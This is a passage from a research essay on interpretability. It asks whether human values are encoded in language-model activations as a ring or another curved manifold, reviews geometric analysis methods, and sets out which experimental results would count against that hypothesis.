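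Sun and colleagues propose an explanation they call lexical mediation. Refusals tend to start with words such as "I can't", and compliant answers with words such as "Here" or "Yes". The two groups of words have different positions on the valence and arousal axes, so steering along an axis makes one group more likely. To test how much these words matter, the researchers kept the model's scores for 21 of them fixed while it wrote. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while doing the same to 21 random tokens changed nothing.

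A value vector could work in the same way. Steering a model towards conformity might make it refuse more often because the vector makes words like "cannot" more likely, without changing how much weight the model gives to conformity. Value steering experiments would therefore need to measure choices that the model can express in several wordings.

The interpretability company Goodfire also states that emotions in Llama 3.1 8B lie along a curved structure. Its post *Meandering on Manifolds* supports this with a UMAP plot of six emotions. UMAP tries to preserve neighbourhoods but can bend and stretch everything else, so a curve in the plot is not evidence of a curve in the activations. The post also describes fitting a manifold to the activations, but it doesn't compare this with a flat fit.

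Its experimental design is more useful because it produces many in-between states, which lists of emotion words lack. After each sentence of a story, the model rated the story so far from 0 to 10 on each of six emotions, and the researchers separately recorded the activation at the end of each sentence.

### Fitting rival shapes to the same activations

Isomap doesn't require a guess about the shape. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) instead test several specific guesses against each other. Each guess is a formula for the expected distance between two items, given their labels. For dates, the label y is the fraction of the year that has passed. The expected distance is |y₁ − y₂| for a line, the straight-line distance between two points on a ring for a circle, and, for a set of clusters,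 0 if the labels are identical and 1 otherwise.

For each formula d, the method searches for a linear map W from the activations to a few dimensions, three in most of the experiments, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

The sum runs over pairs of texts, and x is the activation for each text. The researchers then apply W to held-out texts. They add up the squared differences between the mapped and predicted distances and divide by the sum of the squared predicted distances. This ratio is called stress, and the shape with the lowest stress fits best.

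With this method, Tiblias and colleagues found that a circle usually fitted dates of the year best, while a logarithmic line fitted durations best. They caution that they had chosen logarithmically spaced durations, which may have produced the second result. Shuffling the labels made the fit much worse, so the method does not find its target shape in any data. Rival shapes often had close scores, however, and choosing between them took repeated cross-validation and 500 rounds of resampling.

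The best shape also depended on the question. After the same sentences about people's birthdays, the dates formed a circle at the end of the prompt when the question was who came first in the year, and clusters when it was who was born in spring. Adding noise to the dimensions the method found made the models' answers less accurate, even when there were only two such dimensions. The same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. If values behave like dates, they might form a circle when a model summarises an argument and two clusters when it has to approve or reject a proposal.

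Supervised multidimensional scaling can't distinguish the saddle-shaped ring described earlier from a flat circle, because W can drop the coordinate in which the ring bends. If a circle fits best, that shows the states are in a circular order, but not whether the ring also bends out of its plane.

### Which functions of a concept can a weighted sum read?

The Manifold Probe, which Modell used to change Llama 2-7b's answers about release dates, can detect that missing coordinate. An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the release year, whereas the Manifold Probe also searches for the target. If z is the year and x the activation, it chooses a function f, weights w and a constant b to minimise

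Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The sum measures the weighted sum's error in predicting the function. The other two terms penalise large weights and wiggly functions, with strengths λ₁ and λ₂. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 with zero weights would be a perfect but useless solution. After finding the most predictable function, the probe looks for the next most predictable one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

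In a separate step, an ordinary regression finds the direction u in activation space that goes with each function. The estimated curve is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

The functions that weighted sums can predict describe the shape. If a model represented years on a straight line at equal spacing, a weighted sum could predict only the year itself. Weighted sums can predict cos z and sin z on a flat ring, and also cos 2z on the saddle-shaped ring. Supervised scaling can drop the cos 2z coordinate.

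Modell fitted the probe to activations for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, keeping half of them for testing. The most predictable function was almost the year itself, which matches the earlier finding that dates can be predicted with a linear probe, but other functions were predictable too. After Modell rotated the five best so that each was close to zero for most years, they roughly separated the decades. At layer 16, the weighted sums explained 34% to 44% of the variation in these rotated functions on unseen titles.

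If the decades lay along a straight line, a weighted sum could only rise or only fall across them, so it couldn't be high for the 1980s and low for the decades on both sides. The probe's result is therefore good evidence of a curve, but titles from the same decade may share other features, such as a musical genre, and the probe cannot separate the date from those features. Modell's success in steering with the estimated curve partly answers this objection.

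### What values would need

All of these methods require ratings of how strongly each text expresses each value. People would have to read thousands of short passages and rate them on a continuous scale, as they have done for emotion words. The passages would have to include weak appeals, mixtures of two values, and motives that fall between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle. Earlier value studies lack such data. Abootorabi and colleagues used annotations that mark only which values are present, and Zhang and colleagues used graded scores that GPT-4o produced for single words.

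For Isomap, each point should be a small group of passages with similar ratings, because the twenty named values are too far apart to trace a path between them. Researchers should measure distances directly from the activations rather than from classifiers. They should also run Isomap on the ratings alone. If the passages already form a ring in the ratings, as emotions form a V in theirs, a ring in the activations would not show that the model had added any curvature.

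Supervised scaling would need a distance formula for each view of values. Suppose two passages appeal to benevolence, one with strength 0.2 and the other with strength 1. They should be 0.8 apart on two flat axes, but at the same point on a ring that records only which value a passage expresses. Passages of equal strength could not distinguish these formulas.

The Manifold Probe would need the most data. Modell estimates that the largest models may require tens of thousands of labelled examples, or fewer if researchers first reduce the activations to their main components. Paying people to rate that many passages for twenty values would be expensive. A language model could rate most of them while people checked a sample, but its ratings might have the same distortions as the activations under study.

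Ratings of passages would also show only how a model recognises values. To study its priorities, researchers would have to take z from the model's own choices. For example, they could estimate how much weight it gives each value across a large set of dilemmas and record its activations just before each choice.

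## Which results would count against the hypothesis

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so a researcher could always find one that fits the activations, even with ratings for thousands of passages. If the hypothesis is only that value vectors lie on a smooth curve, no result could count against it. To make it testable, its defenders have to state in advance how many dimensions the set of value vectors has, how large it is and how sharply it may bend.

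*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls the use of the word "manifold" for these shapes partly convention and "partly hope". It leaves open whether real representations meet the mathematical definition.

### Limits on length and bending

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, turn the question into a formal test. They consider only manifolds with a chosen dimension d, a volume (length, for a curve) of at most V and a reach of at least τ. The reach is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Sharp bends lower the reach, and so do separate stretches of a curve that run close together. Their test is whether some manifold within these limits has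 an average squared distance from the data below a chosen error ε.

The ring hypothesis can fail under such limits. A ring of radius 1 is about 6.3 long. Twenty unrelated vectors of length one are about 1.41 apart, so a closed curve that visits all of them must be at least 28 long. If the length limit is 10, the ring passes and the curve through unrelated vectors doesn't. The limits also separate a ring from a filled disc, because a curve can get close to every point in a disc only by winding round many times, which makes it long and gives it a small reach.

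The algorithm outputs either that a good enough manifold exists within somewhat looser limits or that none exists within somewhat stricter ones. For borderline data, both can be true. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, point out that the algorithm's paper leaves key constants unspecified, so nobody can use the test in practice. For the hypothesis about values, the algorithm is mainly useful as an example of what a testable claim has to specify.

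The theory also shows how much data such a test could need. Narayanan and Mitter, in *Sample Complexity of Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, found that the number of samples need not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space, so the thousands of numbers in an activation are no obstacle in themselves. The dimension of the manifold matters much more. In the bound that Fefferman and colleagues derive, the number of samples grows with

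V × [1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)]

With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.5, the second term in the brackets is about 14 for a curve, 200 for a surface and 2,800 for a three-dimensional set. For a profile of twenty independent value strengths, it is about 10²³. The bound covers the worst case, but a test that assumes almost nothing about the shape is realistic only if values have very few dimensions.

### What each claim predicts

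The four claims make different predictions, and some common measurements can't decide between a claim and its denial.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it | What would be uninformative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | Similarities between values in one set of texts recur in an independent set | The two sets of similarities don't match, although the same test detects an artificial pattern of realistic strength | A mismatch with Schwartz's circle, or a test of six foundations that cannot reach significance |
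| Low dimension | A few coordinates, straight or curved, are enough to describe new texts | Even curved models need nearly as many coordinates as there are values | A high number of principal components, or a low number in a study of only a few values |
| Curvature | A bent set predicts the activations for weak and mixed texts better than straight axes do | Sums of straight directions predict those activations equally well | Averages that form a ring, or a linear probe that works |
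| Use | Moving activations along the set changes choices in the matching order | Choices stay the same, although the same method works for a concept such as weekdays | One straight direction changes choices, or a push fails at one layer |

Each claim assumes the ones above it, so evidence against the structure claim would count against all four, while evidence against the use claim would not affect the other three. Isomap, supervised scaling and the Manifold Probe could provide the comparison between curved and flat geometry for the third row.

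### Ten values on a ring

Suppose Schwartz's ten values are 36 degrees apart on a ring, with separate places for conformity and tradition. The cosine is then 0.81 between neighbouring values, 0.31 between values two steps apart, −0.31 at three steps, −0.81 at four, and −1 between opposite values.

The average similarity over all 45 pairs is −0.11. Any ten centred vectors of equal length have this same average, even if their original directions were unrelated, because they must add up to zero. Only the pattern of similarities across pairs, not the average, can therefore show whether there is a ring.

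The ring should be compared with three rival arrangements. In the first, the values are unrelated, and every pair has a cosine of about −0.11. In the second, the vectors encode only how good each value sounds. If self-direction, security, benevolence and universalism sound good and the other six sound bad, scaling the vectors to length one puts each value at one of two opposite points, so every cosine is 1 or −1. This split roughly follows what models criticised in the study of value conflicts by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues. In the third, the values form two tight, opposed clusters, one running from self-direction round to power and the other from security round to universalism.

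| Average cosine | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Unrelated directions | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Good–bad axis | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two clusters | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1 |

The averages for two clusters fall steadily with distance, because values further apart in the order are less likely to share a cluster. A researcher who looked only at these averages would mistake two clusters for a slightly blurred ring.

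The best evidence so far may not distinguish a circle from two clusters. Abootorabi and colleagues studied twenty values, and the best rank correlation they measured with Schwartz's circle was 0.51. Two clusters of ten adjacent values would score 0.55. Two clusters could also get a perfect score on the study's main test of spillovers between values. If steering towards one value raised its whole cluster and lowered the other, the effect would fall steadily with distance round the circle.

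Individual pairs can separate the four arrangements:

| Pair | Ring | Unrelated | Good–bad axis | Two clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power and security | 0.81 | −0.11 | −1 | −1 |
| Universalism and self-direction | 0.81 | −0.11 | 1 | −1 |
| Self-direction and power | −0.81 | −0.11 | −1 | 1 |
| Security and universalism | −0.81 | −0.11 | 1 | 1 |

On a ring, all ten pairs of neighbouring values resemble each other, whereas two clusters of adjacent values always leave two of those pairs on opposite sides. These two pairs are the important ones, and they change if the cluster boundaries do. Noise will bring real cosines closer to zero, but it shouldn't systematically change their signs.

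Real vectors may also mix several patterns. The ring predicts a cosine of −1 between security and self-direction, and between power and universalism. In Jin and colleagues' vectors, the centred cosines were about 0.08 and −0.42, respectively. A ring combined with a good–bad axis would produce this kind of contrast, because both patterns put power opposite universalism, but only the ring puts security opposite self-direction.

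Another useful control keeps the circle but scrambles the order of the values on it. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) does this for software that labels texts with values. Using Schwartz's order instead of a random one lowered a measure of how poorly the predicted labels fit together on the circle by 0.0145 (95% confidence interval 0.0074 to 0.0231), but barely changed the labels' accuracy. The study concerns labels rather than activations, but researchers could make the same comparison with value vectors.

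### Halfway from power to universalism

Power and universalism are opposite each other on this ring. A straight line between them passes through the centre, and two routes of equal length go round the outside, one through security, conformity, tradition and benevolence, the other through achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. The midpoint test moves the value content of a model's activations along the straight line and both outer routes, and compares what the model writes halfway along each, for example when it advises a mayor on how to spend a surplus.

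On both the flat and curved views, the advice should emphasise order and custom halfway along one of the two outer routes, and novelty and pleasure halfway along the other. On the flat view, those points are the two ends of the axis from conservation to openness. Advice that did not change in this way would count against Schwartz's arrangement on either view.

The views lead to different predictions for the straight line. If values are independent straight scales, the line's midpoint is an ordinary state in which the model gives a little weight to both values or not much to either, so its advice should stay coherent and shift gradually. If the model uses only the ring, it never normally reaches the midpoint, so its advice should become incoherent or jump from one value to the other. Wurgaft and colleagues saw such jumps when they steered between weekdays in a straight line.

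A jump can be hard to see in averages. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers steered a model that had inferred a normal distribution with a mean of 300 towards one with a mean of 700. Halfway along the straight line, the mean was about 500, as intended, but the model's predictions were too spread out. Along the curved path, they kept the expected spread. Similarly, a model that gave ruthless advice half the time and generous advice the other half would look balanced on average, so researchers need to examine individual answers.

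Researchers have to replace the value content of the activations instead of adding to it. The average of two opposite steering vectors is close to zero, so adding it changes almost nothing, and the model will answer as it usually does. Both views predict that this answer would be coherent, so it could not help researchers decide between them. Researchers also have to replace the same part of the activation on all three routes, because otherwise a difference in the output might come from how much they overwrote.

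Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) come closest to running this test in *PersonaManifold*. They gave three open models about 2,000 personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. To find a curved path between two personas, they followed the shortest chain of links between nearest neighbours, as Isomap does. They then steered the models along these paths and along straight lines, stopping at ten points on the way.

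For the 50 pairs of personas whose curved path departed most from the straight line, Llama 3.1 8B gave more consistent answers along the curve, with an average similarity of 0.72 against 0.58. For pairs whose paths were nearly straight, the two paths did about equally well, as expected if curvature caused the difference. Moving along a simple arc, which keeps the push at full strength, only raised the similarity to 0.60, so the weaker push in the middle of the straight line probably isn't the main explanation.

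Xu and colleagues also wrote 150 questions based on six psychological frameworks, including Schwartz's values and moral foundations, to find out which personas behave alike. In Llama, straight-line distance correctly identified the more similar of two personas 62.1% of the time. Accuracy was 64.3% for straight-line distance with rescaled axes and 68.2% for distance along the curved paths, so over a third of the improvement requires no curvature.

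Sparse data could account for some of the rest. Xu and colleagues estimate that personas vary in 15 to 23 dimensions. In that many dimensions, 2,000 points are far apart, and the shortest chain between two distant points zigzags even if the cloud is flat. A path through real personas might also keep the answers natural whatever the shape of the set. The researchers did find that estimated curvature still differed between types of persona after matching for density. Running the same analysis on an artificial flat cloud with as many points and dimensions would show more directly how large a gap sparse data can produce. A persona also combines many values with a job and a manner of speaking, so even a perfect result would not show that values have a curve of their own.

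### Real shapes that a study can miss

A null result counts against the hypothesis only if the study could have found the structure. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for such searches, tend to break manifolds into fragments.

Bhalla and colleagues examined how this happens with 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, mixed together in a 128-dimensional space. At best, an autoencoder captures a whole manifold with a small group of features that it always uses together, like a set of coordinates. Shattering is the opposite extreme, in which each feature responds to just one part of the manifold. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many partly overlapping features together capture the manifold.

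Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a manifold took far more features than the manifold has linear dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes similar features for temperature, including one that responds to cold weather and another that responds to extreme heat.

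An autoencoder could split a value ring across several features, with one for security and conformity and another for benevolence. Comparing their directions might not reveal the ring, because features for adjacent parts of a manifold need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. It recovered groups of features for colours, temperature and political bias. Political bias is the closest of these to a value. Failing to find a value manifold by examining only single features, or by grouping features only by direction, is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

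Values might partly escape this problem. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle. Larger autoencoders kept dividing the circle into smaller arcs, because each new feature slightly improved the result. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped doing this. Texts express values with varying strength, so values may be more like the second case. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is typical of real models.

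Small samples can hide a ring even from methods that use the activations directly. Suppose the activations for each value scatter around their true position with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,048 dimensions, and the ring has radius A. If a researcher averages n texts per value, the remaining error in each average has a squared length of about 2,048/n. This shrinks the cosines by a factor of roughly

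A² / (A² + 2,048/n)

For a ring of radius 2 and 200 texts per value, the factor is 0.28, which lowers the cosine between neighbouring values from 0.81 to 0.23. With 2,000 texts per value, the cosine is 0.64.

The score also depends on the layer. With curved distance, Xu and colleagues scored 68.2% in Llama's middle layers and 63.1% in its early ones.

### Planting a ring

Real activations don't scatter equally in every direction, so the formula is only a rough guide. A better way to learn what a study can detect is to plant a ring in real data. The researcher takes activations for texts that have nothing to do with values, gives each text a made-up angle z and adds

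A × (cos z × u₁ + sin z × u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular directions of length one. A colleague who doesn't know the radius A then runs the whole analysis. They repeat this with smaller and smaller rings until the analysis misses, say, one in ten. If the same analysis finds no ring in the real value data, it has ruled out flat rings above that size, but not smaller ones.

Planting the same ring with extra bends would show how sensitive a test is to curvature. *Curveball Steering* (2026) does something similar using artificial activations with adjustable curvature. The advantage of curved steering over straight steering grew with the curvature. The midpoint test might therefore show no difference between the curved and straight routes if the set of values bends only gently.

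Researchers also have to plant flat discs and unrelated vectors, to check that the analysis doesn't find a ring when there is none. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. Researchers who simplify a complicated system often require the simplified version to predict its own future. A version that turns every state into zero does this perfectly, because zero is always followed by zero. This version passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, but failed every time when the test also required it to preserve chosen measurements of the original system.

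A useful test also accepts genuine models, since a test that rejected everything would reject the empty ones too. On artificial systems with known answers, the two requirements together accepted all 24 genuine models and none of 72 empty ones. When a program had to find the genuine models itself, only 17 of the 24 passed.

A test can pass both checks and still not support the intended conclusion. The same paper trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and labelled each feature with the word it responded to most strongly. Its test for such labels rejected all 16 meaningless features. But removing a strongly labelled feature had a specific effect on predicting the labelled word in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for matched control features. A feature that responds mainly to "security" may likewise have no special role in how the model handles security.

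### How 84.5% became 61.5%

Mistakes in the evaluation can also make a weak result look strong. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tests whether a linear probe can tell from a model's activations which of two replies a person preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The first version reported an accuracy of 84.5%. After a correction to the evaluation, the third version, from November 2026, reports 61.5%, while guessing would give 50%.

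Kirin split the data incorrectly in the first version. The probe worked on the difference between the activations for the two replies. Each pair of replies appeared in the data twice, once as preferred minus rejected and once as rejected minus preferred, so the two entries differed only in sign. Because the split was random, the test set contained sign-flipped copies of training examples, and a probe that has memorised one entry automatically gets its sign-flipped copy right. In the corrected version, both entries from a pair are in the same set.

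The leak also led to a wrong conclusion about how the model represents preference. A second probe judged one reply at a time, and 74% of the replies in its test set had a partner in the training set with the opposite label. The probe tended to give a reply its partner's label, so it was right only 21.75% of the time. The first version cited the gap between the two probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. With the data split correctly, the gap was 0.7 percentage points when both probes ranked the same pairs, too small to distinguish from zero.

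Another mistake hid part of the real effect. The second version cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This made 7.7% of the test pairs identical and lowered the probe's accuracy by four to five points.

Studies of values can have similar leaks when one argument has several value labels, as many did in the work of Abootorabi and colleagues. Researchers should keep all texts based on the same argument on one side of the train-test split. A correct split still doesn't separate values from topics, so a study also needs the text-embedding baseline.

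Kirin also specified in advance how to interpret one of the new comparisons, between a network that reads both replies together and one that scores them separately. A confidence interval for the first network's lead that was entirely above zero would count as an advantage. An interval entirely below one percentage point would rule out a larger advantage. Any other result would be unresolved. The lead was 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so the result was unresolved. A study of the value ring could likewise name the smallest correlation with the circle that would matter and call the result unresolved if the interval includes both that number and zero.

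### A test that rejects smoothness

Robinson and colleagues have developed a test whose null hypothesis is that the points form a smooth set. They applied it to token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r. In a smooth set of dimension d, this count grows in proportion to r^d, so doubling the distance doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. On a plot of log count against log distance, the slope is the dimension. If the slope changes sharply within a short distance, the neighbourhood isn't a gently curved manifold.

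Robinson and colleagues rejected smoothness for 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 40 of Mistral 7B's 32,016, 33 of Llemma 7B's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia 6.9B's 50,254. That is only about one token in a thousand, roughly what a significance threshold of 0.001 would flag by chance without correction for multiple testing. The smallest p-values are better evidence against smoothness, because they are below one in a million in every model and, according to the paper, account for multiple testing.

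The estimated dimension also varied widely between tokens. In GPT-2, it was below 20 for a quarter of the tokens and above 531 for another quarter. A single manifold would have the same dimension everywhere, so Robinson and colleagues conclude that the embeddings as a whole don't form one.

The test did not reject smoothness for most tokens, but Robinson and colleagues call this outcome uninformative. There may be too few neighbours for a change in slope to stand out. A constant slope would not be evidence of a curve either, because points spread evenly through a flat region also have a constant slope. In GPT-2, the neighbourhood of the # token passed the test with an estimated dimension of about 53, but Robinson and colleagues don't conclude that it is a manifold.

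The rejections count only if the slope changes at a distance shorter than the reach, which is hard to estimate. A manifold with very tight bends could therefore still fit, although the reach limit that Fefferman and colleagues use would exclude it.

The test also has little direct bearing on values. It examines the vectors for all tokens, many of which are fragments such as "aunder", before the model has processed any context. The hypothesis about values concerns only the part of an activation that carries value content, usually in the middle layers and for whole passages. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities among the tokens persist in a model's output. But their proof concerns representations of entire sequences, and a smooth value ring could still be one component of those. Researchers could run the same test on value content, but they would first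 have to isolate it and collect enough texts to give each point many close neighbours.

### Changing the taxonomy, the layer or the model

After a failed test, a defender of the hypothesis can reply that values do have a geometric structure but the researchers looked for it in the wrong place.

A negative result may mean only that researchers used the wrong list of values. Schwartz's list comes from research on people, and a model might divide values up differently, as the Othello model represented "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white. Proposing a new list is fair if it predicts the similarities in texts that weren't used to make it. If researchers derive the list from a model's similarities and then cite those similarities as confirmation, the test can't fail, because any set of vectors has some arrangement.

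Researchers who find no ring may also have picked the wrong layer. Xu and colleagues reasonably chose each model's layer using 200 personas they had set aside. Searching every layer of a 32-layer model for a ring is riskier. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but researchers still have to correct for the search. Picking a new layer after every failure without that correction is an evasion, as is using different layers for different pairs of values.

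Adding dimensions or allowing sharper bends after a poor fit is similar. Defenders of the hypothesis can do this once and test the new version on fresh data. If they do it after every failure, the limits on dimensions and bends no longer exclude anything, and the curve could fit unrelated vectors equally well.

Finally, defenders of the hypothesis could respond to a failed test by saying that the models were too small. This reply has some support, because larger models matched Schwartz's circle more closely within each model family that Abootorabi and colleagues compared. But it is testable only if defenders name a size at which the structure should appear and don't raise it whenever a test fails. Restricting the hypothesis to closed models such as Claude or GPT would also prevent outside researchers from testing it.
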